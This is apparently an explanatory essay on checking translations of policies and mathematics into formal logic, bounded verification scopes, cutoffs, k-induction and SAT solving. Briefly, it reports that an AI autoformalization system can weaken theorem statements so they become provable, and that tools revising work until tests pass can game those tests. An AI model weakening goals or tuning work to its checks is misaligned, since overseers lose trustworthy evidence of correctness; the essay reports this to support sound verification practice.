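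Human review of the policy may help more. In a small study with an airline's refund policy, reviewers spent several hours correcting the translation with ARc's tools. On 62 test cases, recall rose from 25 to 45.5 per cent and wrong approvals fell from two to none. The reviewers did not use about a third of the tests when making corrections. One fault they found was a missing exception. The policy first denies refunds to anyone who did not travel on a flight that operated, and later grants them to passengers whom the airline refused to board. The program had translated these as two unconditional rules, so a passenger who was denied boarding was both eligible and ineligible, and ARc returned Impossible. The reviewers also found questions the text does not settle, such as whether a passenger who does travel can claim a refund for a five-hour delay.

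The verdicts can also help a chatbot improve its answers. An and colleagues collected policies from six businesses, reviewed the translations, and had a language model revise each rejected answer using ARc's feedback. After three rounds, the share of answers judged Valid rose from 9 to 46 per cent. Most of the gain came from Satisfiable answers, for which the solver supplies one case where the answer is true and one where it is false, so the model can add the missing condition. ARc also judged the revised answers, so the figure does not show how many were correct. In a separate test, 14 of the public questions could not be answered from their documents. After up to ten rounds of revision, ARc approved an answer to one of them, while four other methods each approved answers to between 9 and 14.

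Reviewing policies by hand takes a lot of work. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) announces a tool that revises a policy until it passes the customer's tests. Passing those tests is then no longer independent evidence that the policy is correct, so a customer should withhold some tests from the tool.

### How much the target language matters

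A small language is easier to translate into but can express less. *Resource-Aware Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning for Local Small Language Models* measures both effects with ordering puzzles, in which clues determine the order of up to seven objects. Its language, part of a system called VFR-LLM, has these kinds of constraint:

- before(a, b) or after(a, b), for two objects
- position(a, n), for clues such as "a finished second"
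- type_before(s, t), meaning that every object of type s comes before every object of type t

Every object has a different position. Seven objects have 5,040 possible orders, so the solver simply tries them all.

Ramírez and Alvarez, who built the system, removed the position constraint to measure how much a smaller language limits the solver. They used 120 puzzles from BIG-Bench Hard, a public collection of reasoning tasks, and translated them with a fixed program so that a language model's mistakes could not affect the result. With the full language, the solver solved all 120, which was guaranteed because the researchers had kept only puzzles that the full language can express. With only "before" and "after", it could handle 25, or 20.8 per cent, and gave no answer to the rest. The drop to 25 is the informative result because only the language had changed.

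Qwen3-4B, a model small enough for a laptop, then translated the same puzzles. VFR-LLM solved 93.3 per cent of them, compared with 31.7 per cent when the model answered directly. When the solver ran on the model's translations without further checks, it solved only 27.5 per cent, because the translations contained fewer than half of the required constraints in correct form. VFR-LLM requires each constraint to include a quotation of the words it comes from, and a repair program uses the quotation to correct the notation and the order of arguments. With these repairs, 98 per cent of the required constraints were present.

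These puzzles are so uniform that a fixed program can translate them without a language model, so the repair program may be doing much of the translation itself. The wording of a company handbook is less uniform, so the repair program could do less of the translation there.

Other models gained much less. Gemma-3n-E4B solved 37.5 per cent with VFR-LLM and 35.0 per cent without it. On a different set of puzzles that use types, Phi-4-mini-reasoning fell from 18.3 per cent without the solver to 4.2 per cent with it, and even Qwen fell slightly, from 85.0 to 81.7 per cent. So a language can be rich enough for a task and still be too difficult for a particular model to write.

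Frontier models solve short logic puzzles almost perfectly without help, but they struggle with longer ones. *HyperLogic* includes 100 problems with about 8,700 Chinese characters of background each. No model solved more than 16 per cent of them directly. When the models could write and run code, their scores ranged from 21 to 56 per cent. Adding a library for stating finite-domain problems raised the scores of five of the seven models and lowered those of the other two. The best score with the library was 57 per cent.

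One of those problems limits withdrawals from an account while part of the balance is frozen. Using the library, DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote a constraint that applied only if an early withdrawal had taken place. The solver counted 63,092 possible cases, but the right answer was 55,002, which the same model had found with ordinary Python code.

### Catching a mistranslation

People make these errors too. *HyperLogic* cites an audit that found 42.5 per cent of the formalisations incorrect in FOLIO, a widely used set of English premises with matching formulas. Methods for catching such errors differ in what they compare, and the reversed signing rule is a useful test for each.

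**Source references.** AWS gives each policy a report that links every rule to numbered statements in the source document. This helps a reviewer find sentences that no rule covers and rules that no sentence supports. This check would not catch the reversed rule, because that rule is linked to the right sentence.

**Round-trip translation.** Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, translate a statement into logic, back into English and into logic again. A solver then checks whether the two formulas are equivalent. They tested this on Texas transport and wildlife law. By an automatic measure, rules that failed the check changed in meaning 1.4 to 2.5 times as much as rules that passed.

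Translating a formula into English and back catches unstable translations, but it can miss a wrong formula. Even if ∀x ∃y S(x, y) misstates the original sentence, an accurate translator turns it into "every officer signs off somebody's payments", and then back into the same formula. The error shows only if someone compares the new English sentence with the original.

Clark and Katz (2026), in *FOL-Proof*, measured how often this happens by making a single change to each of thousands of correct formulas. A round trip through small language models caught only 22 and 16 per cent of the altered formulas on two standard benchmarks. On a third set, with longer sentences, it rejected nearly all the altered formulas but also 99 per cent of the correct ones. When models were asked to judge the translations of these longer sentences, the best judge accepted 98.8 per cent of the correct formulas but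 rejected only half of the altered ones.

If two people translate the signing rule independently and their formulas are not equivalent, a solver can find an arrangement that one formula allows and the other forbids. For example, Abbott signs for both colleagues, Baker signs for Abbott, and Cole signs for nobody. An auditor who knows no logic can say whether the rules allow this arrangement.

Disagreement between two translations is much better evidence of an error than agreement is of correctness. When the two AI agents in *HyperLogic* gave different answers, at least one translation needed correction in 86 per cent of cases. When they agreed, both needed correction in 27 per cent. Two models can easily make the same mistake if the common reading of a sentence differs from the intended one.

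*Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (Hall and Eiers, 2026) presents VERIMED, a system that finds ambiguous requirements by having one language model translate each requirement five times and using a solver to compare the results. Of 64 safety requirements for a dialysis machine, 12 produced formulas with different meanings. In the paper's example, the translations differ on whether a temperature range from 33°C to 40°C includes its limits, and the solver returns exactly 33°C and 40°C as the disputed cases. The model then rewrites the requirement until all five translations agree, which happened for all 12 requirements. The rewritten text has one apparent meaning, but an engineer still has to confirm that it is the intended one.

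FOL-Proof uses a hand-built grammar of English as the second translator, so the second translation does not share a language model's tendencies. The grammar lists the possible readings of a sentence, and a solver checks whether the model's formula is equivalent to any of them. For example, "Every student read a book" can mean that all the students read the same book or that each read a book, not necessarily the same one. In the test where each altered formula had a single change, FOL-Proof accepted every correct formula and rejected every altered one on all three sets.

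This accuracy leaves many questions unanswered. When FOL-Proof had to approve every sentence in a problem before a reasoning program could answer it, the program answered between 25.5 and 70.2 per cent of the questions, depending on the benchmark, all of them correctly. The sentences in these benchmarks are short and simple, and each benchmark needed its own settings. The grammar also allows readings that people would rarely intend, such as "no officer is an auditor" for "some officers are not auditors". That reading accounts for several of the few wrong approvals on formulas that language models had written. Because FOL-Proof checks each sentence separately, it would not connect a rule with an exception three pages later, as in the airline's refund policy.

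**Concrete cases.** *HyperLogic* also checks a single translation for errors. To find a missing rule, a program generates situations that the formulas allow, and a checker looks for a sentence in the text that forbids one of them. To find an invented rule, the program removes one constraint and generates situations that the constraint had ruled out. If the text allows one of them, the constraint was too strict. Either test could expose the reversed signing rule without a second translation. The first would generate a situation in which nobody signs off an officer's payments. The second would show that removing the rule allows Cole to sign for nobody, which the text permits.

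Concrete cases help language models as well. Hall and Eiers asked a model 65 questions about what the dialysis machine must do in a given situation. It answered 55.4 per cent correctly without feedback, 80.0 per cent when told which requirements its answer violated, and 98.5 per cent when also given the solver's counterexample. The solver judged the answers against the formal requirements, so an answer that matched a mistaken requirement would have counted as correct.

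VERIMED also revealed a less obvious kind of translation error. One requirement triggers an alarm if the conductivity of the dialysis fluid leaves its permitted range. Another states that the conductivity must stay between 12.5 and 16.0. The solver reported the alarm rule as redundant, because the conductivity can never leave the range if the second requirement is true. Hall and Eiers treat this as a reason for an engineer to look again. The translation probably turned "must stay" into "stays". A solver that takes the requirement as a fact cannot examine what happens when it is violated. Using separate variables for what the machine does and what it ought to do is safer.

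### The same problem in Lean-checked mathematics

A richer logic does not remove the need for faithful translation. The proof assistant Lean checks every step of a proof, including proofs written by AI systems, and a theorem that it accepts is proved. People can still dispute whether the formal theorem is the one described in the accompanying text. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) argues that Lean offers no protection if an AI system mistranslates the statement. A simple example from the paper is "There are infinitely many odd numbers", for which a faithful translation is "for every number n, there is an odd number greater than n". If the translator leaves out "greater than n", the statement requires only one odd number to exist, and Lean will accept a proof of it.

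*The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives an example from calculus, the theorem that a continuous function on a compact set (for real numbers, one that is closed and bounded) attains its maximum. One plausible translation omits the condition that the set contains at least one point. That version is false, so no proof will succeed, and the failure may alert the translator. Another translation swaps the quantifiers and states that for each point there is a point where the function is at least as large. This is trivially true because the second point can be the same as the first. Attempting a proof can therefore expose a translation that is too strong, but not one that is too weak.

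An AI system that has to produce a proof may weaken the statement to make it provable. *Paper2Lean* (2026) describes a system that translates whole research papers and can revise a statement while working on its proof. Four experts compared the results with the original papers and found 21 discrepancies, although Lean had accepted every project and no proof had gaps.

Human authors can also overstate what they have formalised. *A Formally Verified Library of Mathematical Finance in Lean 4* (2026) lists 20 of its own entries that prove less than the textbook theorems they are named after. In 11 of them, the definitions already contain the conclusion, so the proof only extracts it. The library publishes a description of what each entry proves, which is good practice for finite-domain systems too.

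*Navier-Stokes lost in translation* also argues that no automatic translator can resolve every ambiguity, so a trustworthy one must sometimes answer that it does not know. Current models rarely give that answer. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (2026) asked models to judge translations without the context needed to decide. GPT-6 Astra recognised that context was missing in 28 per cent of cases and Claude Opus 5 in 2 per cent. The theoretical limit on resolving ambiguity matters less to a company translating its own handbook, because the translator can ask the person who wrote it.

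A finite domain also makes that conversation easier, because a solver can list all 27 arrangements that the signing rules allow, and the person who wrote the rules can go through them in a few minutes. It is hard to show someone every continuous function that a Lean statement covers.

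## Choosing the domain size

When a claim covers companies of every size, a program can check it for companies with one officer, then two, then three, but it has to stop at some size. Someone then has to decide what the result means for the larger companies it didn't check.

### Finite is not the same as bounded

An exhaustive check can settle whether a statement is true in every company of up to five officers. The claim that it is true in every finite company covers infinitely many sizes, and by Trakhtenbrot's theorem, no program can settle all claims of this kind.

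The proof turns computing machines into formulas. Take any machine of the kind Turing described, with a tape divided into cells and a head that reads and writes one cell at a time. A complete run of the machine is a table with a row for each moment and a column for each cell. In the formula, the objects in the domain serve both as moments and as cell positions, and one relation puts them in order. Other relations record each cell's symbol, the head's position and the machine's state at each moment. The formula makes three demands:

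- In the first row, the tape is blank and the machine is in its starting state.
- Each later row follows from the one before by the machine's instructions.
- In some row, the machine has stopped.

If the machine stops after n steps, a domain of n + 1 objects can hold the table. If it never stops, no finite domain satisfies the formula. A program that could tell whether any given formula is true in some finite structure could therefore tell whether any given machine stops, which no program can do. A claim is true in all finite structures exactly when its negation is true in none, so no program can always tell whether a claim is true in all of them either.

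It follows that no general rule can compute a sufficient scope from the text of the premises and the claim. If one could, a program could settle any claim by checking every structure up to that size. A sufficient scope always exists. If the claim has a finite counterexample, the size of the smallest one is enough, and if it has none, any size is enough. But the smallest sufficient scope can be enormous. One Turing machine with five states and two symbols stops after 47,176,870 steps. The formula for it fits on a page, but the claim that it never stops has no counterexample with fewer than 47 million objects.

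The same problem arises in simple languages, even for programs made only of plain "if" rules, like the Datalog rules for chains of sign-offs. *On the Small-Scope Hypothesis for Testing Answer-Set Programs* (Oetsch, Prischink and colleagues, 2012) proves that no procedure can tell, for every such program and every number n, whether passing all tests with up to n names would show that the program is correct.

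### One officer too many

An inference can pass a check at every domain size up to the check's limit and fail at the next. For example, the officers' two rules guarantee a mutual pair among two officers but not among three.

The claim "some loop contains at most k officers" holds in every company of up to k officers but can fail in a company of k + 1. Suppose we start with any officer, move to someone who signs off that officer's payments, then to someone who signs off that person's payments, and so on. In a company of k officers or fewer, we return to someone already visited within k steps, which closes a loop of at most k officers. But k + 1 officers can form a single ring, whose only loop contains all k + 1 of them.

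For k = 5, the checks at sizes one to five all pass, and size six produces a counterexample. Whatever scope a tool uses, some claim of this form passes the check and is false of larger companies. (The pass at size one is vacuous, because a lone officer cannot satisfy both rules.)

The claim "some loop exists, of whatever length" is true in every finite company, because a walk from each officer to the one who signs off their payments must eventually revisit someone. This argument proves the claim for all finite sizes, which no bounded check can do. The claim can fail in an infinite company. If the officers are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and each one's payments are signed off by the next, no chain returns to its start.

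Other claims fail only at small sizes. If two of the requester's colleagues must approve every payment, a company with two officers can't make any payments, but a larger one can. A tool that checks only companies with exactly ten officers would miss this failure. Alloy avoids this problem because a scope of ten also includes every smaller size. *Deciding the existence of cut-off in parameterized rendez-vous networks* (2020) studies networks in which a property may need a minimum number of participants.

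### Claims that come with a sufficient size

For some fragments, a theorem supplies the scope. The simplest example is EPR, where the bound is the number of names plus the number of leading "there exists" variables. The two-variable fragment also has a bound, but it can grow exponentially with the length of the formula. Momtahan's *Towards A Small Model Theorem for Alloy* outlines a similar result that gives a threshold for some Alloy formulas. If no counterexample exists at the threshold, none exists at any size. Each result applies only if the premises and the negated claim belong to the fragment, which a program can check.

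Sometimes the question determines the domain size. *Modal Object Diagrams* (2014) uses Alloy to check software designs against examples of situations a design should allow or forbid. Each example, such as two departments with the same manager, lists its own objects, so the tool takes the scope from the example and the answer is complete. A rule about every situation the design allows has no such list, so the answer holds only up to the scope the user chose.

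### Cutoffs for identical processes

Many systems can have any number of identical processes, such as servers running the same program. For these systems, *A case study on parametric verification of failure detectors* (2021) defines a cutoff as a number k such that a property holds for every number of processes if and only if it holds for k processes.

For example, a company has one key to its payment system. A clerk may take the key if nobody holds it, and returns it after making a payment. The claim is that two clerks never hold the key at once. If the claim were false for some larger company, some sequence of steps would end with two clerks, say Evans and Ford, both holding the key. If we delete everyone else's steps, Evans's and Ford's steps are still allowed, because removing other clerks can only make the key available more often. The claim would then also be false for a company of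 two clerks, so checking two clerks is enough for every larger company.

This argument works only if the clerks follow identical rules and every remaining step is still possible after the deletion. If the company adds a rule that a third clerk must approve each use of the key, nobody in a company of two can take the key, so the check passes without testing anything. A cutoff proved for one version of a system may therefore be wrong after a small change.

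Checking all sizes is undecidable in general, but *A case study on parametric verification of failure detectors* lists several kinds of system with proved cutoffs, including some that pass messages around a ring, pass a token or decide by quorum. Bhat and Nagar (2022), in *Automating and Mechanizing Cutoff-based Verification of Distributed Protocols*, give the first known cutoffs for many complex protocols. Their method avoids the search for an inductive invariant, which was a large part of the work on Paxos, but it requires a proof that the chosen instance represents all the others.

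Cutoffs can also be too large to use. *Parameterized Verification of Systems with Global Synchronization and Guards* (2020) describes a small process that can reach a certain state only if at least 16 copies take part, so a check with 15 would wrongly report that state as unreachable. For protocols in which one process can broadcast to all the others, the worst-case cutoff grows faster than any tower of exponentials.

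### Bounds on the number of steps

A system that changes over time needs a limit on steps as well as on objects. Bounded model checking describes every run of up to k steps as one formula and uses a solver to search for a run that breaks the claim. A completeness threshold is a number of steps such that if no run of that length breaks the claim, longer runs don't either. *Semi-Automated Modular Formal Verification of Critical Software* (2024) credits the idea to Daniel Kroening and Ofer Strichman.

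For the earlier controller with ten on/off settings, 1,023 steps are always enough. If each step can flip any one setting, ten steps are enough, because no two states differ in more than ten settings, but an engineer has to know that the system works this way. A solver can find a safe threshold automatically by looking for the longest run that never repeats a state. Here such a run can visit all 1,024 states, so this method gives 1,023 again, about a hundred times more than necessary.

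Thresholds can also apply to the size of a program's input. *Completeness Thresholds for Memory Safety of Array Traversing Programs* (2023) contrasts a proof that a program never reads outside an array of up to ten entries with a proof for arrays of any length. The first does not always imply the second, though programmers often assume it does, and *Completeness Thresholds for Memory Safety* (2023) warns that this assumption can give a false sense of correctness. The two papers identify programs for which checking small inputs is enough, mainly those that traverse an array without changing how memory is laid out.

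A program that reads each entry together with the next one makes an error at the last entry, so an array with one entry is enough to reveal it. A program that always reads the third entry fails only on arrays with fewer than three entries, so the check has to include short arrays. But if a program switches to a different method above a thousand entries, a check of arrays with up to ten entries never runs that method.

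### k-induction

Mary Sheeran, Satnam Singh and Gunnar Stålmarck introduced a method in 2000 that covers runs of unlimited length with two bounded checks. It is called k-induction, and a solver has to establish that:

1. The claim holds in the first k states of every run.
2. Whenever the claim holds in k consecutive states, it also holds in the next one.

Suppose a company sets each month's spending limit to the average of the previous two months' limits. The first two limits are 8,000 and 10,000, and the claim is that no limit ever exceeds 10,000.

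With k = 1, the second check assumes only that the current limit is at most 10,000. The solver finds a violation in which the previous limit was 30,000, the current one is 10,000, and the next is 20,000. The company can never reach this state, but the assumption doesn't exclude it. With k = 2, the check assumes that two consecutive limits are at most 10,000. The next limit is their average, so it is also at most 10,000 and the check succeeds. The first two months also satisfy the claim, so it holds for every month, even though the amounts have infinitely many possible values.

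Some true claims fail the second check for every k. Suppose an account starts at zero and each transaction adds or removes 2. The balance is never 7, but the solver can always construct a run of permitted balances that leads to 7, such as 13, 11, 9, 7. A larger k only makes the run start further away. Proving the stronger claim that the balance is always even solves the problem, and k = 1 is enough to prove it. In a system with finitely many states, requiring the k states to be different also works, because no such run exists once k exceeds the number of states.

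### Finite summaries of infinitely many states

A system can have infinitely many states that fall into a few groups. Felli, Montali and Winkler (2022), in *Linear-Time Verification of Data-Aware Dynamic Systems with Arithmetic*, study processes with a finite number of stages and some numerical variables, such as an online auction with variables for the time left and the latest offer. After each sequence of actions, a formula summarises all the values that the variables could have. If the formulas start repeating, the checker has only finitely many cases to examine.

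In one of the smaller examples, x and y start at zero and can take fractional values. Two actions alternate. One sets x to any value greater than y, and the other sets y to any value greater than x.

| Actions so far | Possible values |
|---|---|
| 0 | x = 0 and y = 0 |
| 1 | x > 0 and y = 0 |
| 2 | x > 0 and y > x |
| 3 | y > 0 and x > y |
| 4 | x > 0 and y > x, as after two actions |

From the fourth action on, the last two formulas alternate, so four formulas cover runs of every length. A checker can use them to prove, for example, that neither variable is ever negative.

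Felli and colleagues prove that such summaries exist for several kinds of process, including those whose conditions only compare two values or require a minimum difference between them. They also show that if two processes have finite summaries, so does the combined process that runs them one after the other, or side by side without shared variables. No method works for all processes with unrestricted addition and subtraction, because such processes can imitate any computer program.

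### The small scope hypothesis

If none of these arguments applies, users of Alloy rely on experience. Daniel Jackson and Craig Damon proposed the small scope hypothesis in 1996. In *Alloy*, Jackson states that small counterexamples can demonstrate most bugs. The hypothesis is empirical and concerns the mistakes people make. The loop example shows that it cannot hold for every claim.

Jackson reports that many case studies have confirmed the hypothesis. Researchers ran the analysis at several scopes and found that a small one would have caught every bug discovered. But this evidence leaves out any bug that appears only above the largest scope they tried.

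Seeding a program with faults is a better test, since the experimenter knows how many there are to find. Alexandr Andoni and colleagues at MIT did this in 2002. The fuller version of their work, *An Evaluation of Exhaustive Testing for Data Structures* by Marinov, Andoni and colleagues, covers ten data structures, such as lists and search trees. For each one, they made between 205 and 297 faulty versions of the code by changing one operator, variable or method call. They ran every faulty version on all valid inputs up to a given size, and counted it as caught if it behaved differently from the original.

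| Data structure | Caught at scope 1 | Scope 3 | Scope 5 | Scope 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linked list | 58.2% | 99.6% | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| Search tree | 26.1% | 79.8% | 98.5% | 99.3% |
| Sorted list | 33.3% | 90.0% | 96.5% | 97.4% |
| Binomial heap | 31.2% | 89.7% | 94.9% | 96.9% |
| Heap stored in an array | 39.1% | 69.7% | 89.8% | 96.7% |

Across all ten structures, tests at the largest scopes caught between 88.9 and 99.6 per cent of the altered programs. Some alterations have no effect on a program's behaviour, so no test could catch them. For the structure with the lowest rate, every surviving program that the researchers inspected behaved the same as the original. For another structure with a rate just under 90 per cent, they could not tell whether the survivors behaved differently from the original, but the survivors also passed every test at scope eight.

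One fault in the search tree's code for removing an entry doesn't appear until the tree has five nodes. It affects a loop that runs at most once in smaller trees. With five nodes, the loop should run twice, but the faulty version never stops. Trees of four nodes already execute every line of this code, so a tester who relied on code coverage would have stopped before finding the fault.

Marinov and colleagues also compared exhaustive testing with testing the same number of inputs sampled at random from a range that included inputs one size larger. The exhaustive tests caught more faults for five structures, the same number for three and fewer for two. So covering all small cases was usually at least as good as sampling from the larger range.

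Oetsch and colleagues repeated the experiment with answer-set programs, which describe a problem in rules that a solver uses to find solutions. They took programs from an international competition and defined scope as how many different names or numbers the input contained. Small scopes again caught most faults, but the share caught often rose suddenly as scope increased. For a graph-colouring program, it went from 22 per cent at scope two to 43 at three and 95 at four. For a labyrinth puzzle, it was 6 per cent at scope six, 7 at seven and 94 at eight, so a tester who stopped at seven because the rate had levelled off would have missed 93 per cent of the faults.

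They suggest starting with the number of names in the program plus the largest number of variables in any one rule. Every program they studied needed a larger scope, but only by a few names. The estimate also works for the loops of officers. A loop of k officers needs k variables when written out directly, and the counterexample appears at a scope of k + 1.

Pamela Zave's work on Chord, a protocol that lets computers in a ring find data, gives evidence from a real design. Each computer keeps a list of the next few computers in the ring, so that the ring survives when some of them fail. *Reasoning about identifier spaces* (2016) reports that, with lists of two, going from five computers to six revealed many new counterexamples to draft versions of the protocol. Larger rings and longer lists never revealed any more. Six is small, which supports the hypothesis, but it is twice Alloy's default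 scope of three. The final version also comes with a proof for rings of every size, and Zave used Alloy to check it for up to nine computers to guard against human error in the proof.

AI systems that write designs depend more heavily on the hypothesis. *Verified LLM-Driven Synthesis for Concept Design* (2026) describes a system in which a language model proposes a software design, Alloy searches for a counterexample, and the model revises the design until the search finds none. The researchers limited the search to a scope of three and to ten steps because this kept every check under a minute. For some designs, each increase in scope made the check at least ten times slower.

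The fault-seeding experiments measured how often a small scope catches a fault when nobody has adjusted the program to pass, so they do not cover a model that revises its design after each counterexample. Such a model removes the faults that show up at scope three and may leave those that need scope four. It therefore makes sense to check the final design once at a larger scope that was not used during the revisions. If this check fails, the small scope was not enough for this design and probably won't be enough for others from the same system.

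### What Amazon found with bounded models

Amazon's engineers have used bounded checks on large commercial systems since 2011. They write designs in the language TLA+, and a program called TLC explores every possible run of a chosen instance, such as one with a few servers. *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods* (Newcombe et al., 2015) reports that engineers had applied the method to ten complex systems and found that it added significant value in each.

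The deepest bug they describe was in DynamoDB, a database that keeps copies of customers' data in several data centres. The database's designer had tested it with simulated failures, run it under heavy load for long periods and written detailed informal proofs. It had also been through design and code reviews. TLC still found a bug that could lose data. The shortest run that exposed the bug had 35 steps, with failures and recoveries interleaved with other work in a particular order.

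A bug can thus need only a few servers but many steps to appear, and a check limited to ten steps would miss one that takes 35. The number of steps depends on how much the designer counts as one step. The small scope hypothesis is about the number of objects, and the experiments with data structures provide no evidence about the length of runs.

In another case, engineers knew of a bug that had appeared only after months of testing. TLC found it in seconds, then showed that the fix the team had reviewed still allowed the problem through a different sequence of steps. A stronger fix passed the check. A reviewer who had only replayed the original failure would have accepted the first fix.

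Newcombe and colleagues say that a successful check gives a very high degree of confidence, not a proof for every size. They also say they do not know whether the code correctly implements the design. *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS* (Brooker and Desai, 2025) describes a partial answer to this second problem. Many teams now use a language called P, which looks more like ordinary programming. Since 2023, a tool called PObserve has compared logs from running systems with the behaviour that the P design allows. This can catch mismatches only in runs that have already happened.

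Brooker and Desai report that Amazon still uses full proofs at critical security boundaries, such as the one between a customer's virtual machine and its host computer. Evidence that most bugs show up in small domains is less reassuring there, because an attacker will look for a rare case that breaks the system. The same reasoning applies to the permissions of an AI agent that may be influenced by a malicious instruction.

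### How to state the bound

A tool that simply reports "verified" hides the difference between a proof and an unsuccessful search. *A Dual-Engine for Early Analysis of Critical Systems* (2014) keeps them apart by offering a bounded search and two kinds of proof for the same Alloy text. When its solver returns a possible counterexample marked "unknown", the user learns that the claim may still be true. For the officers' rules, the wording could be:

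| Evidence | Wording |
|---|---|
| The program checked every structure for the listed officers | "Follows for these officers" |
| The program checked all companies of up to six officers, and no theorem covers larger ones | "No counterexample with up to six officers; larger companies unchecked" |
| The program checked all sizes up to a proved bound or cutoff | "Follows for companies of every size", with the theorem and its conditions |
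| The program found a counterexample | "Does not follow", with the counterexample |
| The solver ran out of time or could not confirm its counterexample | "Unknown" |

The report should give a separate limit for each kind of object, the number of steps, and the range of any numbers, since a check with six officers may have allowed only two payments. It should also list the sizes at which the premises can be true. The officers' rules can only be true at size two or more, so the pass at size one is no evidence that the inference is valid.

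If no theorem justifies the scope, the reader needs to know why the author chose it. "The check had to finish within a minute" is an acceptable reason, but it isn't evidence about larger companies. The author can give a stronger reason by seeding their own rules with faults, as Marinov and colleagues did with programs, and recording the size at which the check first catches each one. If the check catches the last fault at four officers and went up to eight, the report can give both numbers.

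## Running the search and producing evidence that others can check

A bounded check with n officers has 2 to the power n² possible structures, so each extra officer multiplies the number to test. A program that tested a billion structures per second would need 69 seconds for six officers, six and a half days for seven, and 40 trillion years for ten.

Solvers can still handle far more than ten officers, because the formula grows much more slowly than the number of structures. Most solvers work on clauses, which join variables or their negations with "or". For n officers, grounding produces n clauses for "nobody signs for themselves", n for "everyone has a signatory" and one for each pair to rule out the two signing for each other. A transitivity rule, such as the one for "outranks", refers to three officers at a time and so produces n³ clauses.

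| Officers | True/false variables | Clauses for the two rules and the negated claim | Clauses for transitivity | Structures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 9 | 27 | 512 |
| 6 | 36 | 27 | 216 | 69 billion |
| 10 | 100 | 65 | 1,000 | about 10³⁰ |
| 100 | 10,000 | 5,150 | 1,000,000 | about 10³⁰¹⁰ |

A million clauses fit easily in memory. But for a thousand officers, encoding transitivity alone takes a billion clauses, which need at least 12 gigabytes, so a check can run out of memory before the search begins.

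### Learning from conflicts

Modern SAT solvers mostly use conflict-driven clause learning, or CDCL. Suppose the company adds a rule that Abbott signs for both colleagues or for neither. Must some pair of officers now sign for each other? Write AB for "Abbott signs for Baker", and so on. After the diagonal cells are set to "no", the premises and the negated claim give eight clauses:

| Clause | Formula | Meaning |
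|---|---|---|
| 1 | BA ∨ CA | Someone signs for Abbott |
| 2 | AB ∨ CB | Someone signs for Baker |
| 3 | AC ∨ BC | Someone signs for Cole |
| 4 | ¬AB ∨ ¬BA | Abbott and Baker don't sign for each other |
| 5 | ¬AC ∨ ¬CA | Abbott and Cole don't sign for each other |
| 6 | ¬BC ∨ ¬CB | Baker and Cole don't sign for each other |
| 7 | ¬AB ∨ AC | If Abbott signs for Baker, then also for Cole |
| 8 | AB ∨ ¬AC | If Abbott signs for Cole, then also for Baker |

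The solver then proceeds as follows:

1. No clause forces a value yet, so the solver picks one and sets AB to true.
2. Clause 4 now forces BA to be false, and clause 7 forces AC to be true. Deriving forced values in this way is called unit propagation.
3. Clause 1 forces CA to be true. Both halves of clause 5 are then false, which is a conflict.
4. The solver traces the conflict back to its causes. Everything followed from AB, so the solver adds a ninth clause, ¬AB.
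5. With AB false, clause 2 forces CB, clause 8 rules out AC, and clause 3 forces BC. Clause 6 then fails. The solver made no choice this time, so it has nothing to reverse, and no structure satisfies all eight clauses.

The claim therefore follows. The six variables have 64 combinations, and the learned clause ruled out half of them. In a large problem, a learned clause often contains only a few of the variables, so it stops the solver from repeating a mistake in many other parts of the search.

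Very hard problems also need to be divided into well-chosen cases. The Boolean Pythagorean triples problem asks whether the positive whole numbers can be split into two groups so that neither contains three numbers with a² + b² = c². Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016), in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, divided the problem into a million cases and ran a CDCL solver on each. To choose the variables that separate the cases, their program tried values and measured how much each one simplified the formula. They estimated that the job would take 300,000 processor hours with the program's standard settings. Tuning the settings to this problem reduced that to 35,000.

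### Symmetry breaking

The officers' two original rules don't mention anyone by name, so renaming the officers turns one permitted arrangement into another. For example, swapping Baker's and Cole's names turns one of the two one-way loops into the other. The 27 permitted arrangements fall into seven patterns, and a solver needs to check only one arrangement of each pattern.

Solvers usually avoid searching equivalent cases by adding clauses that exclude most of the duplicates. Issai Schur's problem, from the early twentieth century, is to find how far one can colour the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on with a given number of colours without giving a, b and a + b the same colour, where a and b may be equal. With five colours, every solution has 120 versions that differ only in the names of the colours. *Schur Number Five* (Heule, 2017) gives 1 the first colour and 2 the second, which is safe because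 1 + 1 = 2 means that 1 and 2 must have different colours. Further clauses fix the order of the other three colours.

Symmetry breaking can also remove a real counterexample if the objects are not interchangeable. Once a rule names Abbott, only Baker and Cole are still interchangeable. Even perfect symmetry breaking would not make it feasible to list every pattern. Ten officers have about 3.6 million orderings, so at least 3 × 10²³ patterns would remain.

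### Decision diagrams

A decision diagram stores a set of structures as one graph. Each node tests one cell of the table and has an arrow for "yes" and an arrow for "no". Every path ends in a verdict on whether the structure belongs to the set. A program keeps the graph small by merging parts that lead to the same verdicts.

For ten officers, about 10³⁰ tables contain a mutual pair. A diagram that tests the two cells of each pair one after the other can represent this set with only two nodes per pair, or 90 in total. If it tests one cell from every pair before the second cell from any, it needs separate nodes for the different combinations of first cells that contained a "yes". With 45 first cells there are 2⁴⁵ combinations, so the diagram needs more than 35 trillion nodes. Some functions have no order that keeps the diagram small. Randal Bryant proved in 1991 that diagrams for the middle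 digits of a binary product grow exponentially in every order.

Diagrams are especially useful for systems that change over time. An engineer starts with a diagram of the initial states, and in a single operation the program adds every state that is one step away. It repeats this until there are no new states to add. If the result contains no forbidden state, the system can never reach one. The engineer checking the controller with ten on/off settings therefore does not need to choose a number of steps in advance.

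### Why the worst case remains

Suppose a company has eleven audits on the same day and ten officers. Each audit needs an officer, and no officer can do two. This is obviously impossible, by the pigeonhole principle, but proving it is very hard for a typical SAT solver. The formula has 110 variables and 561 clauses. Eleven clauses require each audit to have an officer, and the other 550, one for each officer and pair of audits, prevent that officer from doing both.

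A CDCL solver learns only clauses that follow by resolution, a rule that combines "x or A" with "not x or B" to get "A or B". Haken (1985), in *The intractability of resolution*, proved that the shortest resolution proofs of the pigeonhole principle grow faster than any polynomial in the length of the formula, and exponentially in the number of holes. Grosof, Zhang and Heule (2022), in *Towards the shortest DRAT proof of the Pigeonhole Principle*, note that the leading solvers CaDiCaL and Kissat essentially search only for resolution proofs of these formulas, so they need exponential time too. *Generalizing Boolean Satisfiability I* (2011) traces the difficulty to counting, which is awkward to express in clauses.

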